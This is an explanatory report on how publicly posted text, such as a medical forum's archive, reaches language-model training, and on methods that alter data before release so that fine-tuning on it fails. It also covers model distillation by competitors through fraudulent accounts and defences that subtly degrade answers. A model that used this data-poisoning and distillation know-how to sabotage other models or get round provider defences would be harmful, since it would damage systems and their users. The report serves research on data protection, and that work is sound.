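# Preventing unauthorised fine-tuning on publicly released data

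## Why would someone publish a text and still refuse its use for training?

People who try to prevent unauthorised fine-tuning want to keep a text open to human readers while stopping strangers from training useful artificial intelligence on it. The *data owner* is the person or body that publishes the text and decides in what form to release it. The *model owner* collects the published text and trains a language model on it, here without permission. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots.

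A health forum might publish 10,000 questions from patients, each with a doctor's answer. One patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and a doctor explains the risk and suggests an alternative. Other people with the same question can then find the answer through a search engine without needing an appointment. The forum exists to help these readers, so putting the archive behind a password would defeat its purpose. But the forum paid for the doctors' time, and the patients described their illnesses to get advice from a doctor. A company that downloads the archive can train a chatbot to answer the same questions without paying the forum, and patients then have less reason to visit it.

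Researchers have done much the same with real health sites. The dataset *MedDialog* (2020) contains 257,454 English consultations from 2008 to 2020, crawled from two online medical services, iCliniq and HealthCareMagic. *ChatDoctor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) used about 100,000 conversations from HealthCareMagic to train a medical chatbot and about 10,000 from iCliniq to test it, then released both collections to the public. Both were still in circulation in 2025, when *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text, included 111,996 records from HealthCareMagic and 7,231 from iCliniq as test material. A site owner who has a change of mind after such a release can delete the site's own pages but not the copies.

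### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a stretch of text. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, which can be many billions of numbers. Before training, both the weights and the predictions are close to random.

Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, and this measure is the *loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The developer does this for every word in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

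L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(word t | the words before it)

Here T is the number of words the model has to predict. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that word contributes 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it contributes 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it contributes nothing. Researchers often report the *perplexity* instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely words at every step.

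The training program works out, for each weight, whether a small increase or a small decrease would lower the loss on the current batch of text. It moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction, loads the next batch and repeats. If the batch contains the forum's exchange about ibuprofen, the loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words that the doctor wrote after that question. Over thousands of such exchanges, the easiest way to lower the loss is usually to learn something general about how doctors answer patients. But a model can also reach a low loss by relying on an accidental regularity in its training text and then fail on new questions, so developers test it on questions that they kept out of training. Some protections for text work by deliberately adding regularities of this kind.

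Developers train models in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques for building modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and proposes the loss on unseen text as a common measure of progress. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, usually to make it good at a particular task. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, and later training lets the model access it.

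Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning. Today's leading models pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. If each of the forum's 10,000 exchanges runs to 300 words, the archive comes to roughly four million tokens, less than a millionth of such a collection. A model owner who fine-tunes on the archive uses nothing else, so every training step pushes the weights towards the forum's kind of questions and answers.

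Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than it used to. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, explains that full fine-tuning is computationally demanding because it updates every weight, and many current models have tens of billions of them. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a small added set. For each large table of weights W, the developer adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor.

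The smallest version of LoRA adds about three million weights to a model with eight billion. Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a wide range of settings and found that the two perform equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but that LoRA falls behind once a dataset exceeds what the added weights can store. An archive of 10,000 exchanges is well below that limit. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, LoRA needs only about 67% of the compute that full fine-tuning does. Li and colleagues did not need this saving. They started from LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights released by Meta, and taught it basic conversation skills with a general set of 52,000 instructions. They then trained it on the HealthCareMagic conversations for three hours on six graphics processors.

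### What a few thousand good answers are worth

The best reason to take the forum's archive is that small sets of good examples can greatly improve a model. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TextCloak* as the baseline for a method of protecting text. They scored Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion weights, before fine-tuning (its zero-shot score) and after fine-tuning on at most 1,200 examples per task.

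| Task | Training examples | Zero-shot score (%) | Score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 1,119 | 78.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 1,200 | 20.7 | 38.5 |
| Questions from many academic subjects | 1,200 | 36.3 | 49.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 1,200 | 76.6 | 89.3 |
| Programming | 100 | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| Medical examination questions | 1,200 | 63.6 | 67.3 |

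The average rose from 58.3% to 69.4%. The medical gain was the smallest of the six, at 3.7 points, and the fine-tuned model's medical score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs. A slightly larger model, Qwen3-14B, did better in *Tug of Watts* (2026), where fine-tuning raised its average on a group of medical question sets from 74.73% to 81.03%, cutting wrong answers by a quarter.

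Narrow tasks need even less data. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs on Small Medical Datasets* (2025), a study of English and German clinical texts, small models fine-tuned on 200 examples beat larger models at sorting documents into categories. With 300 examples, they nearly matched the larger models at finding medical terms.

Such examples are scarce because producing them takes a lot of work. *Fine-Tuning Open-Source Large Language Models to Improve Their Performance on Radiation Oncology* (2025) describes how a team annotated 7,903 patient cases from its own records and validated each one. The paper reports a great reduction in invented content and significant improvement on three clinical tasks, and it also mentions how much time the collecting and checking took. The forum's doctors have already done the equivalent work on 10,000 cases, so a model owner who downloads the archive can skip it.

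The evidence from real forums is weaker than the evidence from examination papers. Li and colleagues measured how closely ChatDoctor's and ChatGPT's answers resembled those of iCliniq's doctors, on a scale where an identical answer scores 1. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and ChatGPT 0.8406. The gap is tiny, and because ChatGPT is a different model, we can't tell from this comparison how much the HealthCareMagic conversations contributed.

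Romano, Riccio and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *IMB*. They collected 782,644 questions with doctors' answers from two Italian forums, MedicItalia and Dica33, and compared four small models before and after fine-tuning on them. Similarity in meaning to the doctors' answers rose for all four, for example from 0.642 to 0.698 for a model with one billion weights. But three of the four got worse on METEOR, another measure of overlap with the reference answer. Romano and colleagues call the improvements modest. So the archive has some value to a model owner, probably more for a small model that an organisation runs itself than for one that already answers most medical questions well. These experiments don't show how much the forum in particular would be giving away.

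### Why the owner refuses, and in what situation

Money may not be the patients' most important reason for refusing, because their exchanges contain personal details. Romano and colleagues searched about 2,160 of the doctors' answers with a program that detects names, places, email addresses and similar identifiers, and it found some in 27% of them. If the imagined forum resembles the Italian ones, about 2,700 of its answers would contain such details. Romano and colleagues had a language model reword the answers and replace the identifiers, which reduced the share to 1%. Both figures leave out any identifiers the program missed, because they used the same program to check the result. A model owner in a hurry may not clean the text at all. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, make control over one's own data central to their case for protecting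 text, arguing that people who post in public keep an interest in what others do with their words.

A forum can welcome a medical student who reads its whole archive and still have grounds to refuse a model that trains on it, because the model can then answer a million patients a day at almost no cost, or repeat one patient's details to another at any hour. The objection that the student and the model are doing the same thing has more force when the model owner is a research group. Romano and colleagues built their dataset because medical question-and-answer data in Italian hardly existed, and they released it for non-commercial research only. A forum that refuses everybody refuses them too, and its patients might have gained from better tools in their language.

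Zhao and colleagues don't try to settle who is right. They simply assume an owner who is happy for people to read and use the text but objects to anyone training a model on it. They describe two situations in which an owner might hold that position. In one, the owner publishes text online for people to read, such as answers on a community site or course materials. The health forum is in this situation. In the other, the owner has to disclose sensitive or proprietary text, such as clinical records or private content from users, to third parties. For example, a hospital might have to hand patient records to an outside auditor.

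The forum does not know who its readers are, and any of them may be a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. The hospital knows who receives its records and can bind the auditor by contract, but it cannot see what happens to them afterwards. Neither can change a copy after releasing it. Zhao and colleagues assume that the owner has full control over the text before release and none after it.

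An owner in either position can respond in four ways. The first is to signal a refusal or block access, for instance with a notice that crawlers can parse or a server that rejects their requests. The second is to rely on the law, chiefly copyright in the text and data-protection rules for the people it describes. The third is to alter the text before release so that people can still read it normally but a model trained on it learns little that carries over to new cases. The fourth is to look for evidence afterwards that a particular model trained on the text, either by testing how the model responds to it or by hiding a statistical mark in the text before release.

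## How does published text end up in a language model?

The forum's exchange about ibuprofen reaches a language model through a series of copies, and the forum can influence only the first, when its server sends out the page. Most companies don't describe the rest of the process in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), about the open language model of the same name, gives the number of documents that remained after nearly every step.

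### From web page to training example

A crawler downloads a page, then follows its links to other pages. Many AI developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2008. According to *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text for training, anybody may use the archive for free, even commercially. The archive holds only a fraction of the web, so a given page may be missing from one release and present in the next. Large developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

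The crawler saves the page's raw code, in which menus, buttons and advertisements surround the patient's question and the doctor's answer. An extraction program then tries to keep only the main text. The choice of program affects how much text ends up in the corpus. *AICC* (2025) ran two extractors on the same crawls and applied identical filters afterwards, which produced one corpus of 372 billion tokens and another of 317 billion.

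The Olmo developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. They threw out spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages cluttered with symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English. They then removed duplicates in three passes.

| Stage | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 |
| After the rule-based filters | 38.8 |
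| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 |
| Web pages used in pretraining | 3.15 |

About one in eighty raw documents made it into the pretraining data. The forum's page probably has a better chance than that, because much of the filtering removed duplicates, spam and foreign-language pages.

The next step favours the forum's kind of writing. The developers trained a small classifier to score the quality of each page. Their examples of good text included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their examples of poor text came from a general sample of the web. A patient's question followed by a doctor's clear reply looks a lot like the good examples. The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, dropped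 much of the weakest text and repeated some of the best up to seven times, so a doctor's good answer could appear several times in the training data.

Developers often publish the cleaned text as a corpus for others to download. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, has 15 trillion tokens. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus of two trillion tokens built from crawls made between 2013 and 2024. A model owner who pretrains on such a corpus can use the forum's text without contacting its server.

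After pretraining, developers may turn the same kind of text into exercises. Olmo 3 went through a short extra stage called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens selected to build particular skills. For part of this material, the developers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments from Reddit forums on academic subjects as multiple-choice questions. To test these questions, they continued training one copy of the model on ten billion tokens of web text and another on half web text and half Reddit questions. The second copy scored three points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. About 101 million of the rewritten documents went into the final midtraining mixture.

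A page without a question in it can also become an exercise. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) made about 18 million templates from questions and requests that real users had written, then matched them to web documents and filled them in to produce billions of question-and-answer pairs. A template such as "Can I take one medicine together with another?" would suit a plain leaflet on ibuprofen as well as the forum's exchange.

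### Why deleting the page does not bring the text back

The forum loses control when its server answers the crawler's request, because every later step takes place on somebody else's machines.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, measured how much text was collected from sites that later blocked the crawler. They examined FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb with the highest scores for educational quality, and sampled 25,000 addresses on popular sites from each release since 2015. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those pages. The blocks applied only to new crawls, so the old copies stayed in the dataset.

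Deleting a page can keep its last version in a corpus. When the Olmo developers found several near-identical copies, they kept the most recent one. If a forum corrects a dosage in an answer and the crawler returns, the corrected page can replace the old one in the next corpus, but a deleted page leaves no newer copy to replace it. Corrections don't always work either. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that versions of a page from different dates can differ just enough to pass the duplicate filter, so that both remain.

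Old copies can also be used to train new models for many years. The crawls behind *CuraWeb* go back to 2013, so an answer the forum deleted in 2015 could still be used to train a model in 2026. Deleting a copy after training does not change the model's weights. Anthropic tells people who ask about their personal data that its models do not store text like a database and cannot access the original training data, and that this limits its ability to identify information about a particular person.

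### How much models depend on scraped text

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that text derived from Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training corpora of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Five years after GPT-3, web pages from the same archive supplied 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The web's share of training text has not clearly grown, but the amount of text has. The European Union requires developers to describe their training data on a form with three size bands, the highest of which starts at ten trillion tokens of text. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion weights, in that band.

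OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both report more than ten trillion tokens of text and name Common Crawl as a source. Neither company gives the share that came from the web. OpenAI says its crawled data spans about March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015, so some of that text must come from crawls run by others.

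A developer who avoided unlicensed text would have much less to work with. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, while the Olmo developers had 36.5 terabytes of web pages left after removing duplicates.

Some publishers have sold access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde*, *Bild* and others allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked those of its competitors, and attribute this to licensing agreements. The forum may not be able to get such an agreement. OpenAI states that it does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data, and that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content to users, or access to archives and other material that is not public. The forum has already published its whole archive, so it has less to offer.

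In December 2024, some observers expected the supply of text to run short. CSPLA (2024), which advises the French culture ministry on copyright, reported that the amount of human data on the web was shrinking and that training on synthetic data (AI-generated text) made models worse. Developers have since found more usable text in the old crawls. The usual filtering rules would have kept 12.7 billion of the 39.1 billion documents in *CuraWeb* at that stage, while looser rules kept 34.2 billion. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also did not find that the quality of the text was falling. The share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

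Synthetic data is now a normal part of training data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, and synthetic text made up about 58% of the midtraining mixture for Olmo 3. The results depend on the kind of text. Patel and colleagues report that pretraining on their generated pairs beat standard pretraining on tests of free-form answers. The Olmo developers tried five kinds of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection and kept only the question-and-answer pairs, because the other four did worse than natural text.

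Much of this synthetic text is made from people's web pages, as the Reddit questions were, so there is still reason to take the forum's archive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) give a stronger reason for web text to matter less, which is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successful attempts, shifts the focus away from pretraining on the internet.

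### Training, search and live reading

An AI company's program that appears in a website's server logs may be collecting text for training or doing something else. OpenAI uses separate programs for separate purposes, and a website owner can allow one and refuse another.

| Use | What happens to the forum's page | OpenAI's program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | It joins trillions of tokens from which a model learns to predict text | GPTBot |
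| Fine-tuning | It becomes one of a small set of examples for a particular task | GPTBot |
| Search indexing | The search system stores it in order to find it and link to it in answers | OAI-SearchBot |
| Live reading | A program fetches it to answer one user's question | ChatGPT-User |

Scraping is the automated collection of pages, which can then be used for pretraining, fine-tuning and a search index. In live reading, a program fetches a particular page after a user asks for something. The page's text goes into the model's input for that answer, and the model's weights don't change. OpenAI warns that robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what they may collect, may not apply to these visits. If the forum deletes the page, later live visits find nothing, and the search index can drop it at its next update.

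Text collected for one purpose can still be used for another. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it only once and use the results for both training and search. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe a less obvious route. Suppose the forum blocks GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, and a user asks ChatGPT about ibuprofen. ChatGPT fetches the doctor's answer, and part of it appears in the conversation. If OpenAI later trains on that conversation without further filtering, the forum's text ends up in the training data despite the block. OpenAI does train on some ChatGPT conversations, depending on users' settings, but has not disclosed whether it removes text from sites that block GPTBot.

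The forum can lose visitors to live reading even if nobody ever trains on its archive. Altering the text to make it hard to learn from would do little about this, because the chatbot only has to read the page once, as a patient would, and doesn't need to learn anything lasting from it.

### What is known about fine-tuning on scraped text

The clearest cases come from developers who published their methods, such as the ChatDoctor researchers and the Allen Institute, which used Reddit questions. Evidence about commercial models is patchier. *To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect images and text from unauthorised fine-tuning, cites reports that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4 without the creators' consent. Those reports concern training in general and don't establish that OpenAI fine-tuned on the transcripts.

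Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling company Surge AI, that listed websites for contractors to use or avoid while they helped Claude learn to write better responses. Web pages can thus influence fine-tuning through the people who write the examples, without a crawler copying the pages into the dataset. OpenAI also reports working with experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work. The largest companies may therefore rely less on scraped examples for fine-tuning than a small developer would, but they publish no figures that would show whether this is so.

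Public information about training data has become scarcer in some respects. Wan and colleagues score AI companies out of 100 for openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. The 2025 scoring used new criteria and covered a different set of companies, so the averages are not strictly comparable, but Meta, Mistral and OpenAI each lost more than ten points.

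The European Union's AI Act now obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and regulators could enforce this from August 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the official form asks for a summary of the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without identifying the releases they had used. Knowing the releases would have let outsiders look up the pages.

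The researchers have since found more. Their running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. They gave OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The form has no separate entry for fine-tuning data. Maynard points out that it covers whether a developer used a type of source but not how much, and that nobody audits the answers. OpenAI's list of the most relevant sites it crawled includes "community and general-interest sites", so the forum's owner cannot tell whether the forum is one of them.

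## What exactly does the data-owner and model-owner setting assume?

The forum can't follow its text through the process that turns web pages into training data, so researchers who design protections concentrate on the moment of release, which the forum does control. Java and colleagues describe that moment in terms of two parties. The data owner O holds a clean dataset of paired inputs and outputs, (X, Y). For the forum, X is a patient's question and Y is the doctor's answer. In a dataset of film reviews, X might be a review and Y the label "positive" or "negative". The owner applies a function T to the inputs and publishes

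(T(X), Y)

instead of (X, Y). The model owner A downloads the published pairs and fine-tunes a model M on them. O then judges the outcome by M's score on clean pairs that were never published, because the people who use M will ask it ordinary questions.

T can't depend on M, since A may choose a model that O has never seen or cannot obtain. It must also preserve the meaning of each input and leave the outputs unchanged. Swapping "positive" and "negative" would easily ruin the model, but it would also mislead human readers.

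Java and colleagues call the published dataset unlearnable if an arbitrary model, after fine-tuning on it, fits the published pairs well but does badly on the clean test pairs. Their method, RegText, inserts a few rare words into the inputs. They tested six models, and no experiment can cover every possible model.

Leaving the doctors' answers (Y) unchanged means patients can still trust the dosages in them. But these answers are the part of the archive that cost the forum most to produce, and the forum publishes them exactly as the doctors wrote them.

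### The owner's problem contains the model owner's problem

Zhao and colleagues, whose TextCloak trains a language model to rewrite the inputs, describe the same conflict as one problem inside another. The model owner takes whatever text is online and adjusts the weights until the loss on that text is as low as possible. The data owner moves first and tries to foresee the result. Out of all the readable versions of the text, the owner wants the one that leaves the finished model making the most mistakes on clean questions. Mathematicians call this a bi-level problem, because the owner can't score any version without first working out what the model owner's training would do with it. In symbols:

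θ\* = the weights θ that minimise L_train(θ; D′)

D′\* = the version D′ in C(D) that maximises L_eval(θ\*; D_eval)

D is the clean dataset and D′ is a candidate protected version. C(D) is the set of versions close enough to D for people to use. L_train is the training loss, and L_eval is the error on D_eval, a set of clean questions that the model owner did not train on.

The owner can't calculate θ\*, because the real model, its settings and the rest of its training data are all unknown. Zhao and colleagues therefore fine-tune a surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, on each candidate version and measure how much worse it gets. The method works only to the extent that the real model reacts as the surrogate did.

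The protected version counts as "close enough" to the clean one based on two scores. One compares their meaning and should reach at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. The other measures whether the protected version is about as predictable as the original to GPT-2, a small older language model. Both scores cover the question and answer together, although only the question changes. If a patient writes two lines and the doctor replies with three paragraphs, most of the text is identical in both versions, so the similarity score could stay high even after a substantial change to the question.

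### What each side knows

Two other papers change the assumptions. *ExpShield*, by Liu, Tran and colleagues, presents a way to stop a model from repeating a web text word for word, and sorts model owners by how far they will go to get the text. MMGuard, Zhao and colleagues' method for pictures with accompanying text, sorts data owners by how much they know about the model.

| Setting | What the data owner knows | What the data owner changes | What the model owner does |
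|---|---|---|---|
| RegText | Nothing about the model | Adds words to the inputs | Fine-tunes any model, including ones the owner cannot obtain |
| TextCloak | Open models to use as surrogates, and a small clean test set | Rewrites the inputs | Uses any model and method, knows the text may be protected, and may reword it, train the model to resist small changes, or dilute it |
| ExpShield, conservative | Open models to use as surrogates | Adds invisible characters to the page | Obeys the site's crawling rules |
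| ExpShield, moderate | Same | Same | Ignores the rules but does not try to remove the protection |
| ExpShield, aggressive | Same | Same | Ignores the rules and tries to find and strip the protection |
| MMGuard, white-box | The exact model | Alters the image slightly and adds a short phrase to the text | Either trains in the standard way or tries to defeat the protection |
| MMGuard, gray-box | The model's family or design | Same | Same |
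| MMGuard, no-box | Nothing definite about the model | Same | Same |

MMGuard's white-box results are an upper bound on how well it would work in practice, because data owners rarely know exactly which model will be fine-tuned on their data. The forum is in the no-box setting.

Liu and colleagues designed ExpShield for the moderate model owner. They argue that stripping the protection without damaging ordinary text takes a lot of work and exposes the model owner to legal trouble, and that most misuse comes from negligence. This is reasonable for a developer who processes billions of pages and never looks at the forum in particular. It is much less so for a small company that wants the forum's archive for a medical chatbot, which has good reason to inspect and clean 10,000 exchanges. For fine-tuning, it is safer to assume a suspicious model owner, as TextCloak does.

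### How to tell whether a protection worked

A protection succeeds if people can use the published text as before and a model fine-tuned on it does no better on clean questions than it did before fine-tuning. The training loss can't show whether this has happened, and it can mislead both the data owner and the model owner.

Java and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on clean and altered versions of three datasets. The loss fell faster and further on the altered versions, so a model owner watching only the loss would have thought training was going better than usual.

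A data owner can overestimate how much protection a low training loss gives. Many earlier protections change the data to make the training loss as low as possible, on the theory that a model with an easy shortcut stops learning anything else. This is far easier than solving the bi-level problem, and *MMGuard* describes it as a workable substitute. But *TextCloak* points out that a low training loss need not mean much harm to a large language model, which already knows a great deal from pretraining. A model that has read thousands of pages about ibuprofen can use that knowledge to fit a doctor's answer about the drug, and may hardly need the shortcut.

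So the owner needs test scores on clean questions, and one score isn't enough. A model that scores 65% after training on protected text may have learned almost nothing or nearly everything on offer. That depends on its zero-shot score and on the score it would have reached with the clean text. *Gain removed* combines the three:

gain removed = (clean − protected) / (clean − zero-shot)

Suppose a model scores 60% before fine-tuning, 80% after fine-tuning on the clean text and 65% after fine-tuning on the protected text. The clean text raised the score by 20 points and the protected text by only 5, so the protection removed 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gain. A figure of 100% would mean that fine-tuning on the published text doesn't improve the score on this task, and 0% would mean that the protection had no effect.

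Similar losses in points can remove very different shares of the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean text raised Qwen3-8B's score by 12.7 points on reading comprehension and 6.2 on programming. TextCloak lowered those scores by 5.5 and 7.3 points, which removed 43% of the gain in reading and 118% of the gain in programming, where the model ended up slightly worse than before fine-tuning.

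The percentage of the gain removed becomes unreliable when the clean gain is small, because the formula divides by that gain. On the medical questions, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 63.6% before fine-tuning, 67.3% after training on clean examples and 41.2% after training on TextCloak's version, so the gain removed is about 705%. The clean score had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. A clean score one standard deviation higher would have given 500%, and one standard deviation lower would have given more than 1,300%. The 26-point fall is real and large, but the percentage shows little beyond the fact that TextCloak removed more than the whole gain.

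A low zero-shot score can also exaggerate the gain from fine-tuning. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 18.6% on school science questions before fine-tuning and 64.9% after. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so Phi-4 was probably not answering in the format the test required. Part of its 46-point gain may come from learning that format, which a model owner could teach with any other set of multiple-choice questions.

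### No benefit, or a damaged model

An owner may want the text to be useless for training, or may want it to harm any model that trains on it. The first aim is met when gain removed reaches 100%. The second requires training to leave the model worse than it was before. Damage to the whole model also requires worse performance on tasks unrelated to the published text.

In *TextCloak*, Zhao and colleagues state the modest aim that a model should benefit little from the text. But their objective keeps rewarding mistakes on the clean questions even after the model falls below its zero-shot score, so the method also pushes towards damaging the model. Liu and colleagues want only to prevent a model from revealing the protected text, and they say that the owner does not seek to make the model better or worse overall.

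There is some evidence that harm spreads beyond the training tasks. Java and colleagues trained models on ten datasets and tested them on 18 others. The score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 58.6% to 51.0%. But all of these datasets involve judgements such as positive or negative, so the result doesn't show whether the model also got worse at arithmetic or conversation.

A data owner who refuses all training gains less than it might seem from damaging the model. A careful model owner keeps a copy of the original weights, tests the fine-tuned model, and discards the new weights if the score has dropped, losing a few hours of computing. Damage mainly hurts model owners who don't test, or who mixed the forum's text with other data and can't tell which part caused the drop. It can also hurt the people who use that model, who never copied anything from the forum.

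### Where real scraping departs from the setting

The formal setting assumes that the model owner receives finished pairs, but a crawler collects web pages. A model pretrained on such a page learns to predict every word, including the doctor's answer that T left unchanged. RegText and TextCloak alter only inputs, while ExpShield works on running text and so doesn't need pairs. A model owner can also rewrite the page into new pairs, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Reddit threads. The model owner then decides which part is the question and which is the answer, and the rewriting may accidentally remove the data owner's changes.

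The setting also assumes that the protected version is the only one in circulation. *TextCloak* assumes that the model owner has no access to the clean dataset, and Zhao and colleagues treat a partial leak as an extreme case. But a forum that has been online for ten years usually has clean copies in circulation, because public crawls already contain many of its old pages. T can protect only what the forum publishes from now on. Liu and colleagues similarly limit their claims to original text that other sites haven't copied widely.

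Timing favours the model owner too. The forum applies T once, while the model owner can wait for a better model or for somebody to publish a way of removing the protection. A forum that altered its archive in 2024 would have tested the changes on surrogates from that year, but a model owner could train a 2026 model on that archive. The forum can calculate gain removed for its surrogate, but not for a model that a stranger trained in private, because it would never see the outcome.

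Finally, T does nothing about live reading, since it deliberately keeps the text understandable.

### When the AI developer is the data owner

AI developers now face a version of the same problem. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls a legitimate and widely used method. When a competitor distils a model without permission, the company behind the teacher is the data owner, because it sells the model's answers but doesn't allow others to train on them.

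A few thousand answers can be enough to fine-tune a model usefully. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 examples in two languages to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

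Distillation changes the roles in the formal setting. The competitor writes the questions (X), so the developer can alter only the answers (Y). In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) urge American developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. They also warn that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, which makes the distillers adaptive model owners in practice.

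Unlike the forum, the developer can see which account sent each question, treat suspected distillers differently from other customers, and change its defences every week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), distillers especially want the reasoning that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes before its final answer. A student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The summaries removed 42% of the gain from distillation if the student had scored 60% beforehand, or 83% if it had scored 70%.

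许 reports that, because of these defences, Anthropic turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, some developers had to update their software, and a small number of legitimate requests are blocked but still cost the customer money. Anthropic puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%.

Most of the accusations are against Chinese companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused the United States of a double standard, because American companies distil models too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened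 countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

Sources also disagree about how much Chinese models gained from distilling American ones. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. AsiaOne quotes a US official with a similar view, but it also quotes two people familiar with Chinese developers' work who call distillation only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how good each Chinese model would have been without the American models' answers, and nobody has published that comparison.

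Distillation itself is not illegal, according to AsiaOne, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models. US officials told Chinese regulators at a July meeting in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

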